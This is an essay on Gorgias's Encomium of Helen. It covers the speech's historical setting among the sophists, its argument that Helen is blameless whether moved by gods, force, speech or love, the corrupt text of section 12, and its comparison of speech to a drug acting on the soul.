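# Gorgias's Encomium of Helen and the claim that speech works on the soul like a drug

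## Helen, the sophists and persuasion in fifth-century Athens

The *Encomium of Helen* is a short speech by Gorgias of Leontini, a Greek orator and teacher of speaking active in the late fifth century BC. An encomium is a formal piece of praise, and this one also defends Helen of Troy, who in Greek legend left her husband for a Trojan prince and so brought on the Trojan War. Gorgias argues that she deserves no blame, whether the cause was the gods, physical force, speech or love. His best-known claim is that speech acts on the soul as drugs act on the body, so a woman talked into leaving home is as innocent as one carried off. Scholars call the speech the *Helen* for short and cite it by its 21 numbered sections.

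### The myth

Helen is the daughter of Zeus and Leda, the most beautiful woman alive and the wife of Menelaus, king of Sparta. Paris, whom Greek authors also call Alexander, is a son of King Priam of Troy. He stays in Menelaus's house as a guest and sails home with Helen. Menelaus and his brother Agamemnon raise a Greek army to bring her back, and in the tenth year of fighting they destroy Troy.

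The outline of the story leaves open how Helen came to be on the ship, and a poet could give more than one answer within a few lines. In Aeschylus's tragedy *Agamemnon*, first performed in Athens in 458 BC, the chorus accuses Paris of stealing another man's wife, then describes Helen passing through the gates "with light step" and bringing Troy destruction instead of a dowry. Later it calls her ruin to ships, men and a city, punning on her name, which sounds like a Greek verb for destroying.

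Gorgias argues against this tradition. In the English version edited by Rosamond Kent Sprague (1972), *Gorgias' Encomium of Helen*, he complains that the poets have become "univocal and unanimous" against Helen and that her name now calls up misfortune. He is exaggerating. In *Gorgias*, an edition of the surviving works with a commentary, Spatharas (2001) points out that the poets disagreed about her and that the defence of Helen as a victim of the gods is as old as the *Iliad*, where Priam tells her that he blames the gods and not her. Since this defence was not new, Gorgias had a reason to make her position look more desperate than it was.

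### Gorgias and the trade of the sophists

Gorgias came from Leontini, a Greek city in eastern Sicily. He was born around 485 BC and died around 380 or later. Most ancient writers who give his age at death put it between 105 and 109, and Spatharas sees no reason to doubt that he lived past a hundred. He had a brother, Herodicus, who was a physician. Little else about him is certain before 427 BC, when he was about sixty and Leontini sent him to Athens at the head of an embassy to ask for help against Syracuse. Even this account depends on combining two sources, since Plato names Gorgias as the ambassador, while the historian Thucydides dates the embassy but does not name him. Modern scholars usually call this his first visit to Athens, though no ancient author does.

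Gorgias taught in Athens for money and moved from city to city, like other professional teachers. He spent time in Thessaly and at Elis, and spoke before the crowds at Olympia and Delphi. The citizens of Argos disliked him enough to penalise anyone who attended his lessons. Delphi had a golden statue of him. The travel writer Pausanias says he paid for it himself, while Cicero says the Greeks put it up in his honour. Plato mentions Meno and Polus as his pupils. Roman-period writers add Isocrates, though Spatharas advises caution on that point.

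Such a man was called a *sophist*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011), the word at first meant a sage or an expert, and during the fifth century it came to mean a professional educator who toured the Greek world, teaching above all public speaking and success in life. Sophists had no organisation or common doctrine. Hippias lectured on astronomy, arithmetic and ancient history. Prodicus specialised in distinguishing near-synonyms. Protagoras offered to teach the management of a household and of a city. Gorgias, if Plato's character Meno can be trusted, laughed at colleagues who promised to make people good, and thought his job was to make them clever speakers.

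Sophists could earn very large sums. Prodicus charged one drachma, about a day's wage for a skilled craftsman, for a lecture on the correct use of words, and fifty for a full course. Plato has Hippias boast of making more than 15,000 drachmas on a single visit to Sicily.

The argument from likelihood best shows what pupils paid the sophists to learn. It suits any case where nobody can establish the facts. A weak man on trial for assaulting a strong one can argue that he was unlikely to pick a fight he was bound to lose. If the strong man is on trial instead, he can argue that he was unlikely to attack someone weaker because everyone would suspect him. Protagoras advertised the general skill as making the weaker argument the stronger.

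Athenians wanted such lessons because of how their city made decisions. As Brown (2024) describes in *The Dangerous Game of Persuasion*, the Assembly and the courts settled disagreements by vote, but only after hearing speakers. Power therefore went to whoever persuaded best, and ambitious young men looked for teachers and handbooks. This arrangement made other Athenians nervous because the rich could buy the best courses, and some of the best teachers were foreigners with no stake in the democracy. Aristophanes made the new education a subject of comedy in the *Clouds*, and Plato's hostile portraits did most to give "sophist" its modern sense of a dishonest arguer.

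### Six Greek words

Gorgias argues in ordinary Greek words, several of which have no exact English equivalent. The most important is *logos*, which can mean speech, an account or an argument. Kahn (1998), in *Gorgias (late 5th century BC)*, glosses it as discourse, including both eloquence and skill in argument. In the *Helen* it covers poetry, magic spells, speeches in court, the theories of astronomers and the debates of philosophers. So when Gorgias claims that *logos* overpowers people, his claim covers proofs as well as incantations. A reader who thinks the two work differently has to find the difference elsewhere, because the word doesn't distinguish them.

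*Logos* acts on the *psyche*, the soul or mind. English translations can hide this. Where the Greek of *Encomium of Helen 7-9* has speech deceiving Helen's *psyche*, Sprague's version has "heart". Speech changes the *doxa* in the *psyche*, meaning opinion or belief as opposed to knowledge. Gorgias calls *doxa* slippery and insecure. The Greek word for a drug, *pharmakon*, can mean either a medicine or a poison.

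That leaves *bia*, physical force, and *peitho*, persuasion. *Peitho* is also the name of a goddess, and it is often hard to tell which meaning an author intends. A character in a lost play by Euripides says that Peitho has no temple except speech. Binghamton University's *Peitho Readings*, a study guide to the ancient passages, remarks that the goddess in this line can hardly be told apart from persuasion itself.

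### Persuasion and force before Gorgias

Greeks normally treated *peitho* (persuasion) and *bia* (force) as opposites, and Athenians took some pride in relying on persuasion. A funeral oration attributed to Lysias, which Brown quotes, praises the founders of the democracy in these terms, saying that wild animals rule one another by force, whereas human beings ought to settle what is right by law and persuade one another by reason. Athenians sacrificed to the goddess Persuasion every year and kept a seat for her priest in the theatre of Dionysus. In Greek art, according to Theoi's *Peitho*, a collection of ancient passages about the goddess, she runs away from the scene of a rape, where force has replaced persuasion.

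A story in Herodotus depends on the same contrast. After the Greek victory over the Persians at Salamis in 480 BC, the Athenian general Themistocles demanded money from the island of Andros. He told the islanders that the Athenians had come with two great gods, Persuasion and Necessity. (Plutarch, retelling the story centuries later, makes the second god *Bia*, or Force.) The Andrians answered that they had two gods of their own, Poverty and Helplessness, and would pay nothing. The story shows an Athenian backing persuasion with a fleet, which differs from the free agreement that the funeral oration celebrates.

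An older reason for unease was Peitho's association with Aphrodite, the goddess of sexual love. Sappho made Peitho Aphrodite's daughter, and Pindar called her Aphrodite's herald. In this context persuasion meant seduction, and Brown notes that it could work through jewels and perfume as easily as through words. The Greeks who painted Peitho in flight distinguished seduction from rape, but poets describing the experience of desire still used the language of coercion. In an ode by Pindar, Aphrodite teaches Jason spells to steal Medea's heart, "driving her with Peitho's lash". Vase painters often placed Peitho beside Helen and Aphrodite, which Spatharas takes as evidence that persuasion was already one of the traditional explanations of Helen's departure.

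Aeschylus gives the plainest statement that persuasion can act as force, a generation before Gorgias's embassy. At lines 385 to 386 of the *Agamemnon* the chorus sings, in Brown's translation, that "unhappy Persuasion, insufferable child of Ruin, overpowers him". The Greek verb for "overpowers", *biatai*, comes from *bia*, "force", which is supposed to be the opposite of persuasion. Translators have sometimes softened this. In his 1926 version, Herbert Weir Smyth calls the goddess "Temptation" and has her merely drive men on.

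In Aeschylus, the man whom Persuasion overpowers represents the rich wrongdoer, and the chorus names Paris as an example. No remedy helps such a man, no god listens to his prayers, and he is destroyed as a criminal. For Aeschylus, a person can act under the compulsion of Persuasion and still be guilty. Gorgias agrees that persuasion compels people, but denies that those it compels are guilty. In his *Helen*, persuasion overpowers Helen, while Paris is the persuader and carries the blame.

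Aeschylus also shows persuasion doing good. The trilogy that opens with the *Agamemnon* closes with Athena thanking the same goddess, Persuasion, for helping her talk the Furies, the spirits of vengeance, out of their anger. Brown thinks that a good Persuasion is hard to separate from a bad one in Athenian literature. Buxton's *Persuasion in Greek Tragedy* (1982) treats the relations between persuasion (*peitho*), deception and violence as a standing interest of Greek culture. Gorgias's audience would have been familiar with the suspicion that words can force people, but not used to hearing it as a ground for acquittal.

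### The speech and its text

The *Helen* is a display speech, written to show the orator's skill rather than to win a vote from a jury or assembly. It fills about four pages in English. Gorgias ends by calling it a diversion for himself, and scholars still disagree about how far this retracts his argument. The style is extravagant even for Greek oratory, with balanced clauses and words that echo one another in sound. Sprague's translation preserves a little of this in the claim that a woman carried off by force should be "pitied rather than pilloried".

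Nobody knows when Gorgias wrote the *Encomium of Helen*. Some scholars have tried to date it by comparing it with Euripides' *Trojan Women*, a tragedy of 415 BC in which Helen defends herself before Menelaus. Spatharas finds these attempts fragile because no evidence from outside the speech supports them and the resemblances are too general to show who borrowed from whom. The date "late fifth century" is only a rough estimate based on the course of Gorgias's career.

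The uncertain dating only slightly weakens the case that the *Helen* is the earliest surviving argument that persuasion excuses the person persuaded. Poets such as Pindar and Aeschylus had called words powerful long before, but only in passing and in verse. Gorgias gives reasons, goes through kinds of speech one after another, and draws a conclusion about blame. Euripides' Helen, even if she came earlier, does not rest her defence on the power of speech; she blames Aphrodite, Menelaus for leaving her alone with his guest, and Hecuba for giving birth to Paris. Almost everything the other sophists wrote is lost, however, so an earlier argument may have existed. Spatharas more cautiously calls the part on speech one of the earliest theoretical treatments of how speech works on the mind.

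The surviving text is also damaged. The two chief manuscripts date from the twelfth and fourteenth centuries AD, roughly fifteen hundred years or more after Gorgias. Francesco Donadi, who edited the Greek text in 2016, examined all 38 surviving copies. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review's account of his edition, *Gorgias. Helenae encomium* (2017), explains why the text is hard to repair. Ancient authors hardly ever quote the speech, so there is little to check the copies against. Because Gorgias was famous for symmetry, earlier editors also felt free to add or change words wherever a sentence failed to balance, so some of the symmetry in the printed texts was theirs.

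Section 12, where Gorgias compares persuasion with compulsion, is one of the most corrupt passages in the text. Kathleen Freeman marked it as corrupt in her English summary, *Encomium on Helen* (1948). In Sprague's version, persuasion has the form of necessity but lacks its power, whereas in Spatharas's, persuasion does not look like compulsion but has the same power. Both versions then conclude that the persuader does the wrong and the person persuaded is wrongly accused. Spatharas's reading fits that conclusion much better, because Gorgias can acquit Helen on this ground only if persuasion is as strong as force.

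## The argument that Helen bears no blame

Gorgias accepts that Helen went to Troy and argues only about whether she deserves blame for it. In some Greek versions of the story, she never reached Troy, and Echeñique, in the annotated translation *El Encomio de Helena de Gorgias el Leontino* (2014), finds it intriguing that Gorgias doesn't use these versions to question the voyage. After a short passage on her birth and beauty, Gorgias declines to name the man who took her, since telling people what they already know gives them no pleasure, and turns to the likely causes of the voyage.

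Gorgias also doesn't say what Helen is accused of, which might be deserting her family, betraying her country or causing the war. Echeñique (2012), in *El Encomio de Helena y la responsabilidad moral*, suggests that he didn't need to choose, because his argument would clear almost anyone of almost anything. That breadth is a reason to be suspicious of the argument.

### Gods and abductors

In section 6 Gorgias lists four possible causes of Helen's going to Troy: the gods sent her (he counts fortune and necessity together with them), a man carried her off by force, speech persuaded her, or love captured her. The manuscripts omit love here, but Spatharas and most other editors add it because Gorgias later discusses it as the fourth cause and names all four when he sums up. He supposes each cause in turn to be the true one and argues that Helen would then be blameless, without ever trying to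 find out which it was.

Gorgias first argues that if a god sent Helen, the god should take the blame and she should go free. Human planning cannot stop what a god wants, he says, because it is natural "for the stronger to lead and the weaker to follow", and a god is stronger than a human being in force, in intelligence and in everything else. Some scholars have read this as praise of power. Spatharas disagrees, and the argument supports him, because Gorgias needs only the factual claim that a weaker thing cannot stop a stronger one. Gorgias does not say that the stronger has a right to do as it likes, and he blames the stronger party both here and in the next case, where it is the abductor.

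A Greek audience might not have agreed that blaming the god clears Helen. Robert Wardy, whom Echeñique quotes, points out that Greeks could attribute an act to both a god and the person who did it, and still blame the person. The chorus in Aeschylus treats Paris in much this way. Echeñique thinks Gorgias can avoid this difficulty because his argument clears Helen on the ground that the god overpowered her, whoever began the chain of causes. This fits the text, where Gorgias appeals to strength. But Gorgias still assumes that gods act on people by force, as abductors do. If a god instead made Helen want to go, her case would look much more like the case of love.

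The argument from force takes up only section 7. Gorgias says that if a man seized Helen, he wronged her, so he deserves blame, loss of rights and punishment, while she deserves pity for losing her country and her friends. Spatharas notes that much of the vocabulary is legal. The charges rise in seriousness, ending with *hybris*, an outrage meant to humiliate the victim.

Hardly anyone would dispute this verdict, and Engler (2025), in *Helen's argumentative coherence and the didactic element of Gorgias' rhetoric*, thinks Gorgias places it early for that reason. The cases of the gods and of force get the audience used to the pattern that coercion removes blame before Gorgias applies it to speech and love. Engler admits that the pattern is simpler than the way people assign responsibility. Courts hold people partly responsible for harm they did not intend. Protagoras reportedly spent a whole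 day with Pericles discussing whether the thrower, the umpires or the javelin was responsible when an athlete's javelin accidentally killed a man. Gorgias instead assigns all the blame to one party.

### The case of speech

Gorgias devotes the middle seven of the Encomium's 21 sections (8 to 14) to speech. He needs the space because he is arguing against what his audience would expect. As Wardy remarks, quoted by Spatharas, an ordinary defender would say that Paris forced Helen and would deny that she was persuaded, since giving in to mere words was what made her guilty. Gorgias grants that she was persuaded and says that the persuasion was a kind of force.

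Gorgias begins section 8 by supposing that speech persuaded Helen and deceived her soul, and says that even then she is not difficult to defend. In his most famous description, he calls speech a "powerful lord" that accomplishes the most godlike works with the smallest and least visible of bodies. The works he names are stopping fear, removing grief, creating joy and increasing pity. All four are changes of feeling, and he has not yet mentioned a decision or an act.

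The description also depends on a play on words. The Greek for "lord" here is *dynastes*, and Gorgias supports it by saying what speech can do, using the related verb *dynatai*, "can". A. W. H. Adkins, whom Spatharas quotes, observes that by etymology a *dynastes* is simply "one who can". Everybody would grant that speech can cheer or frighten people, but because *dynastes* ordinarily meant a ruler, an incautious listener could think Gorgias had shown that speech rules.

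He goes on to poetry, spells, arguments and drugs to explain how speech gets its hold on the soul. Leaving that explanation aside, the case runs as follows:

1. If something stronger than a person made her act unavoidable, she is blameless, and the blame belongs to whoever used it on her.
2. Speech can change what people feel and believe.
3. On most subjects, most people have only opinion to guide them, and opinion is unsteady.
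4. So speech that persuades a soul compels it, both to believe what the speaker says and to approve what he does.
5. This compulsion is as powerful as physical force.
6. Speech persuaded Helen.
7. Therefore the man who persuaded her did wrong, and people are wrong to blame her.

Gorgias never states the general rule about blame in the first line of the argument, but carries it over from the cases of the gods and of force. He only supposes, for the sake of this case, that speech persuaded Helen. The claim that persuasion compels is the one that needs defending, and it combines being persuaded that something is so (*belief-persuasion*) with being persuaded to do something (*action-persuasion*). These are different, since someone may come to believe that Troy is a finer city than Sparta and still stay in Sparta. Most of what Gorgias tells us about poetry and astronomy concerns feelings and beliefs,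 and a spectator who weeps at a tragedy does not usually try to help the characters. He moves from belief to action in a single phrase of section 12, about approving "the things done".

Greek grammar also makes it too easy for Gorgias to move from a claim about souls to a verdict on Helen without appearing to change the subject. *Logos* is a masculine noun and *psyche* a feminine one, so, as a note in Echeñique's translation explains, "he who persuaded" and "she who was persuaded" can mean either speech and the soul or Paris and Helen.

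### What survives of section 12

The beginning of section 12 is damaged. *Gorgias' Helen*, a literal English translation that shows the gaps, has "what hymn came . . . similarly. . . though not young". Neither the hymn nor Helen's age makes sense here. Otto Immisch, an earlier editor whom Engler quotes, said that one must either guess or despair.

Editors have guessed at the wording of the passage in which Gorgias compares persuasion with force. Spatharas replaces "hymn" with "speeches" and "not young" with "not willing", so that Gorgias asks what prevents us from thinking that Helen went because of speech, as unwillingly as if someone had seized her by force. Echeñique's translation, which draws on conjectures by Friedrich Blass, Hermann Diels and Douglas MacDowell, keeps "hymn" and takes it as a song of praise that reached Helen against her will. Both versions add that persuasion drives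 out a person's reason and has the same power as compulsion. MacDowell also gives persuasion that power, but George Kennedy's translation in Sprague's collection does not.

Most of this damage need not affect the argument. The phrase "has the same power" comes just after the square brackets Echeñique uses to mark conjectural words, and after the last gap in the literal version. What the phrase originally referred to is less certain, but the next sentence is intact. In it Gorgias says outright that speech compelled the soul it persuaded, and he then blames the persuader for using compulsion. The steps about compulsion in the list above therefore don't depend on a modern guess.

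The word "unwillingly" in section 12 depends on an editorial conjecture. This matters because a critic will say that a persuaded woman goes willingly. A character in Plato's *Philebus* even reports that Gorgias thought persuasion superior to other arts because it makes everyone its willing slave, without force. A defence of Gorgias should therefore not rest on his having called Helen unwilling. The same caution applies to the idea that persuasion drives out reason.

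### Love, and the verdict

Poets who condemned Helen usually said that she fell in love. In sections 15 to 19, Gorgias uses a theory of sight to turn this accusation into an excuse. He argues that the things we see have a nature we do not choose, and that through sight they shape the soul, even its character. Soldiers who see an enemy in bronze and iron, for example, may take fright at the sight. They often run from a future danger as if it were already there, forgetting both the law and the advantages of winning. Some people who have seen terrible things never recover. Paintings and statues, however, please the eyes and can fill people with desire.

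Gorgias asks why anyone should be surprised if Helen's eye took pleasure in Paris's body and passed desire on to her soul. Spatharas notes that in this wording her eye does the looking, and nobody can hold an eye responsible. Early Greek thinkers disagreed about whether the eye sends out rays, receives images from objects, or does something of both. Gorgias's argument relies on the eye only receiving images, but he doesn't argue for this.

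Gorgias ends his argument with a dilemma about love. If Love is a god, he has a god's power, and a weaker being cannot drive him off. If love is a human disease and an error of the soul, it is a misfortune, not a crime. The first option repeats the principle from section 6. The second is weaker, because people do blame one another for some errors of the soul, such as cowardice.

The example of the soldiers also poses a problem for Gorgias. He says that they "often" run, which implies that they sometimes stand. Aristotle later objected that people who blame attractive things should blame themselves for being so easily caught. Echeñique constructs the reply that if practically everyone finds massed weapons alarming, the alarm comes from human nature, and we can infer nothing from it about a particular soldier's character. But Echeñique also sees that this explains the alarm and not the running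 away. Likewise, Helen could have found Paris beautiful without leaving home.

In section 20 Gorgias lists the causes again in reverse order and asks how anyone can justly blame Helen, since she is "utterly acquitted of all charge" whichever of them caused her to do what she did.

### Compelled or deceived

When Gorgias supposes that speech "persuaded and deceived" Helen, he treats two excuses as one. Under the *compulsion excuse*, she is blameless because something stronger made her act unavoidable. Under the *deception excuse*, she is blameless because someone misled her about what she was doing. The two excuses need different facts to support them. W. J. Verdenius thought that Gorgias equated persuasion with deception. Spatharas replies that speech in the *Helen* deceives only under certain conditions.

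Compulsion excuses Helen only if Paris's speech was too strong for her to resist, whether or not it was true. "Too strong" is hard to define here because persuasion changes what Helen is trying to do, so she no longer struggles as she would against an abductor. Gorgias could answer that this is worse, since a captive at least keeps her own mind. But Spatharas, following Martin Ostwald, says that necessity compels people because they see no workable alternative. By that standard, Paris must have made staying in Sparta seem impossible, and making Troy attractive would not have been enough.

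The deception excuse requires that Helen believed a falsehood that kept her from knowing she was wronging Menelaus, even if the speech was not irresistible. If Paris convinced her that Menelaus was dead, she did not knowingly desert a husband. If he only exaggerated the wealth of Troy, she was misled about what she would gain but still knew what she was doing to Menelaus. She must also not have been at fault for believing him. In section 11, Gorgias says that people rely on opinion because they cannot easily remember the past, examine the present or foresee the future. This explains how a careful person can be deceived, but it doesn't show that Helen was careful. Gorgias never reports what Paris told her, so nobody can say whether the excuse applies.

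A juror is a clearer example. In section 13 Gorgias mentions contests in which a speech "written with art but not spoken with truth" wins over a great crowd, and Spatharas takes him to mean the law courts. Suppose an accuser makes such a speech against an innocent man. One juror listens attentively to both sides, believes the accuser and votes to condemn, and the man dies. The deception excuse fits this juror well, and he doesn't need to claim that he could not have resisted the speech. The accuser misled him about the question he had to decide, he had no means of investigating it himself, and his vote would have been right if the speech had been true.

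Suppose that the juror slept through the defence. The accuser still deceived him, but his ignorance is partly his own fault. Or suppose he sees that the accuser is lying, but the speech has made him so angry with the defendant that he condemns him anyway. He can then plead only that his anger was too strong for him, which the dead man's family is unlikely to accept. These differences matter a good deal to most people's judgement of the juror, but they don't matter on Gorgias's premises, because speech moved him in every case.

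The same premises imply that the juror deserves no credit for a correct verdict. If an equally skilful speech is true and persuades him to condemn a guilty man, it has compelled him just as much. Gorgias began the *Helen* by saying that it is equally wrong to blame the praiseworthy and to praise the blameworthy, but his argument would mean that persuaded people deserve neither praise nor blame.

### Is the list of causes complete?

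A note at the end of *Gorgias' Helen* connects the plan of the speech with a pattern of argument in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, in which a speaker divides a question into its possible answers. This works only if the speaker includes every possibility. Gorgias leaves out an obvious one, that Helen thought the matter over and decided to leave. In section 19 he rules this out, saying that she went "not by the plans of the mind" and not by "the devices of art", but he gives no evidence.

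Gorgias could reply that every decision starts from something a person has seen or heard, so Helen's decision to leave would come under speech or love. His list of causes would then be complete, but only because it covered everything anyone does. No one would ever act by "the plans of the mind", and he could not use the phrase to distinguish Helen's conduct from any other.

The causes also overlap, as Spatharas notes. Love may be a god, and Paris may have courted Helen with words. The overlap doesn't weaken Gorgias's argument if each cause was overwhelming on its own. It is more of a problem if Helen was half persuaded and half in love, and neither would have been enough to get her onto the ship. Gorgias discusses only cases with a single cause. His best answer is probably that pressures add up, just as two men can carry off someone who could have fought off either of them alone.

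### Does being caused to agree mean being compelled?

To show that Paris compelled Helen by persuading her, Gorgias would have to show that she would have agreed however bad his reasons were. It is not enough that she could not help agreeing. A pupil who follows a proof in geometry cannot help agreeing with it either, but she would have rejected a bad proof. Her agreement depends on whether the reasons are good, while an abductor can hold someone by force without giving any reasons. If the pupil's agreement counted as compulsion, teachers would be compelling their pupils, and informing a person would be no different from overpowering her.

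Gorgias's best evidence that speech can overpower people is the court speech, where the crowd responds to skill and not to truth. It supports the narrower claim that some speech overpowers people, and parts of the text fit this reading. In section 14, the "evil persuasion" that drugs the soul is only one of several effects of speech. In section 11, Kennedy translates Gorgias as saying that everyone who persuades does so by a false argument, but Spatharas translates the line as an exclamation about how many people have persuaded how many others in this way. Gorgias also says that he will free Helen from blame by reasoning and show the truth. If all persuasion were deceit, he would be deceiving his audience as Paris deceived Helen.

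The narrower reading, on which Gorgias claims only that some speeches overpower the soul, fits section 12 badly. He does not write "some" there, and Spatharas takes him to be generalising about every persuaded soul. The narrower claim is still the better argument, but it needs the further premise that Paris's speech was one of those that overpower. Gorgias's only evidence for this is that Helen went, and she might have gone for other reasons.

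### Who else goes free?

Echeñique finds one line of thought behind all the excuses. A person sees or hears about something outside her, it causes a feeling, and the feeling causes an act. The origin of the act is therefore outside her, as it is when someone pushes her. Since nearly every act begins with something seen or heard, by this reasoning almost nobody is to blame for anything. A man whose friends talk him into a robbery would be as innocent as Helen, and so would her accusers, who got their low opinion of her from the poets.

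Gorgias can reply that he has shifted the blame to the persuader. If a ringleader talks ten men into a robbery, the ringleader is still guilty. This reply has some force, but it clears all ten men, including any who knew better and could easily have refused. On the narrower reading, he could say that persuasion excuses people only when they had no fair chance of resisting it. That would excuse the attentive juror but hold the angry one responsible for his vote. Gorgias does not give the facts needed to decide whether it would excuse Helen.

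It is also unclear whether Gorgias can still hold Paris guilty. In section 4 he says that Helen's beauty filled a great many men with desire. If the sight of Paris could compel Helen, the sight of Helen could presumably compel Paris, and if the gods arranged the voyage, they arranged his part in it as well. Gorgias does not raise the question. He blames Paris only in the cases of force and speech, where he has not supposed that a god or love was driving anyone. But the causes can occur together, so a god or love might have driven Paris even when he used force or speech.

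Gorgias's contrast between love and "the devices of art" gives him a better reply. Love might explain why Paris wanted Helen, but not the speech he made to get her, because deceiving someone takes planning and skill. Gorgias says Helen's departure involved neither. Paris could then be guilty and Helen innocent even if both were in love. If a god also planned the speech, Paris would be innocent too, and Gorgias would have to blame the god, as he does in section 6.

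## How speech acts on the soul: the comparison with drugs

To acquit Helen on the ground that she was persuaded, Gorgias must show that words can overpower a person, and in sections 8 to 14 of the *Encomium* he explains how they might. He argues mostly from examples. He says that poetry, spells, lectures, trials and debates all change people by acting on the *psyche* from outside. The comparison with drugs comes last and covers every kind of speech.

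### A ruler with a tiny body

Gorgias gives speech a body, the smallest and least visible there is. Homer had already given words wings, as Spatharas points out, so the idea of words travelling through the air was old. Łapiński (2025), in *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza*, mentions two things Gorgias might have meant by this body, invisible particles or the speaker's tongue. Particles fit the wording better, because a tongue is visible. They would also suit the physics of Empedocles, a Sicilian philosopher whom later writers described as Gorgias's teacher. Barnes (2022), in *Gorgias on Speech and the Soul*, summarises Empedocles' theory of perception, in which objects give off streams of matter and each sense organ has pores that admit only the streams that fit them.

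Greek medical writers also explained visible effects by invisible causes. Spatharas cites a sentence from the treatises attributed to Hippocrates in which air is the greatest *dynastes* in everything. Gorgias applies the same word to speech. His phrase sounds poetic, but a listener who knew the science of the day could have taken it as a claim about physical causes.

Gorgias says that speech has a tiny body, and this matters to his defence of Helen. If speech physically enters a person, it is the same sort of cause as an abductor's hands, only harder to see. He keeps to this picture throughout. Poetry enters its hearers, spells merge with opinion, and persuasion shapes the soul (the Greeks used the same verb for moulding and stamping). The hearer does nothing in any of these descriptions, but Gorgias doesn't argue for describing hearing this way. Even if sounds are tiny bodies that enter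 the ear, the hearer may still think about what they mean before agreeing.

### Poetry and spells

Gorgias defines poetry as "speech with meter". The definition looks dismissive, though Spatharas doubts that Gorgias meant it that way. It lets Gorgias attribute all of poetry's effects to speech, and his audience already accepted that poetry had those effects. He says that hearers shudder with fear, weep with pity and ache with longing. The soul experiences "a suffering of its own", in Kennedy's translation, at the good and bad fortunes of other people.

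For comparison, Spatharas cites a passage in Plato's *Ion* where a professional reciter of Homer describes his work. Ion says that his eyes fill with tears at the pitiful passages and his hair stands on end at the frightening ones. From the platform he can see his listeners weeping too. He watches them closely, because if they cry he will laugh over his fee, and if they laugh he will cry over the money he has lost.

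Ion's audience is good evidence that speech can produce feelings that listeners did not choose, and that a speaker can produce them for profit. It is weaker evidence that speech can change beliefs. People who weep for Hector's widow do not believe she is in front of them, and they go home with much the same opinions as before.

Gorgias uses spells as his example of how opinion changes. He says that the power of a spell merges with the soul's opinion (*doxa*), and then charms, persuades and alters the soul. Greeks used spells to attract lovers and also to treat the sick. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates describes a headache remedy of a leaf and a chant, and says that the leaf does nothing without the chant. Drake (2021), in *The Compulsion of Bodies*, notes that people in the fifth century often grouped the vocabularies of medicine, enchantment and oratory together. Gorgias's audience would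 therefore have seen poems, spells and drugs as more closely related than a modern reader does.

The next sentence of section 10 is obscure. Gorgias mentions two arts of witchcraft and magic, and adds the words "errors of soul" and "deceptions of opinion". Some scholars take the two arts to be sorcery and magic, others poetry and prose. Barnes thinks Gorgias is describing a two-step process in which speech deceives opinion and opinion then misleads the soul. The Greek probably doesn't settle the matter, but Barnes's reading fits the previous sentence, where the spell reaches opinion first, and explains why Gorgias goes on to ask what is wrong with opinion.

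### Opinion as the weak point

In section 11, Gorgias argues that speech is powerful because most people have a limited grasp of the past, present and future, and so depend on *doxa* (opinion). If they fully knew all three, speech would not have the same power. He seems to accept that someone with knowledge would be harder to sway, an idea that matters more in his other works.

Łapiński and Spatharas differ on how severely Gorgias judges human limits. Łapiński reads the trio of past, present and future as an old poetic formula, which Homer uses for the seer Calchas and Hesiod for the Muses. Gorgias would then be measuring people against prophets and gods, and everyone would permanently fall short. Spatharas reads the passage more mildly. Gorgias writes that it is "not easy" to recall, examine and predict, which leaves it possible, and he says "most" people, not all. The milder reading is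 closer to the wording, and it also makes the power of speech depend on the listener. For example, a juror who remembers how the same accuser behaved at an earlier trial has some protection that a juror without that memory lacks.

Barnes explains the weakness of *doxa* (opinion) by comparing it with sight. In section 13 Gorgias speaks of "the eyes of opinion", a phrase that Barnes has found nowhere else in Greek of the period. On this account, speech reaches the soul through opinion, as visible things reach it through the eye. But the eye sees an object whose nature, as Gorgias says when he discusses love, we do not choose, while speech is not constrained by an object in this way. Someone in Sparta who hears about the walls of Troy must rely on the speaker for their height, which someone standing below them could see.

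The comparison with drugs is helpful, but it leaves out that people judge what they hear by other things they have heard and seen. A Spartan who has visited several cities, for example, will doubt a report of a wall a mile high. Barnes admits that Gorgias never explains how speech acts on opinion, or how opinion acts on the soul.

Gorgias doesn't use the word *doxa* consistently. Futter (2011), in *Gorgias and the Psychology of Persuasion*, distinguishes three senses. In section 11, *doxa* is a second-rate mental power that people fall back on. In section 13, it is the state of taking something to be true. In section 9, where Gorgias announces that he must prove his point to his hearers by *doxa*, it is something a speaker puts forward. Futter suspects that Gorgias varied the meaning on purpose, to let the audience feel how slippery opinion is. That is hard to prove, but section 9 does suggest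 that Gorgias thinks his own demonstration relies on opinion as unstable as that in everybody else's speeches.

### Astronomers, court speakers and philosophers

In section 13, Gorgias uses three kinds of speech to show that persuasion moulds the soul as it wishes: the theories of astronomers, speeches in contests such as trials, and the debates of philosophers.

Gorgias says that astronomers replace one opinion with another and make incredible and unseen things appear to the eyes of opinion. Spatharas illustrates this with Anaxagoras, a philosopher of the generation before Socrates, who taught that the sun, moon and stars are fiery stones, that the sun is larger than the Peloponnese, and that the moon gets its light from the sun. Nobody could see any of this by looking at the sky. Aristophanes made fun of such lessons in the *Clouds*, where Socrates explains thunder as the collision of clouds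 full of water. His elderly pupil Strepsiades accepts the theory because his own bowels make the same noise.

Editors disagree about whether the artful but untruthful court speech delighted the crowd (*eterpse*) or turned it (*etrepse*, with two letters swapped). Kennedy translates the verb as "bends". Spatharas keeps "delighted", and the Greek text printed in Sententiae Antiquae's *More on the Pharmacology of Language* has *eterpse*. The choice matters because "delighted and persuaded" suggests that the speech persuades by giving pleasure, although Gorgias joins the two verbs only with "and".

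Kennedy also calls these contests "logically necessary debates", as if Gorgias had formal proof in mind. The Greek adjective comes from *ananke*, necessity. It may mean that the arguments compel their hearers, or that the speakers are under compulsion, since a defendant has to defend himself. Spatharas thinks both readings are possible and leans towards the second.

Gorgias says that philosophers' debates show how quickness of thought makes belief easy to change. Scholars have tried to identify these philosophers with particular people, including Socrates. Spatharas thinks this is unnecessary, and takes Gorgias to mean a debater's readiness to drop one view for another when the argument requires it.

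A modern reader would expect Gorgias to separate people who give reasons from people who play on a crowd, but he lists these three as instances of one thing. In each case he considers only whether opinion changed, not whether it changed for the better. He mentions truth when he discusses the court speech, so he knows that a speech can be skilful and false, but he doesn't think its falsehood changes how it works on the soul. Parmenides, a philosopher of the early fifth century, had called the way of truth the path of Persuasion because Persuasion accompanies truth, whereas Gorgias's list connects persuasion with skill.

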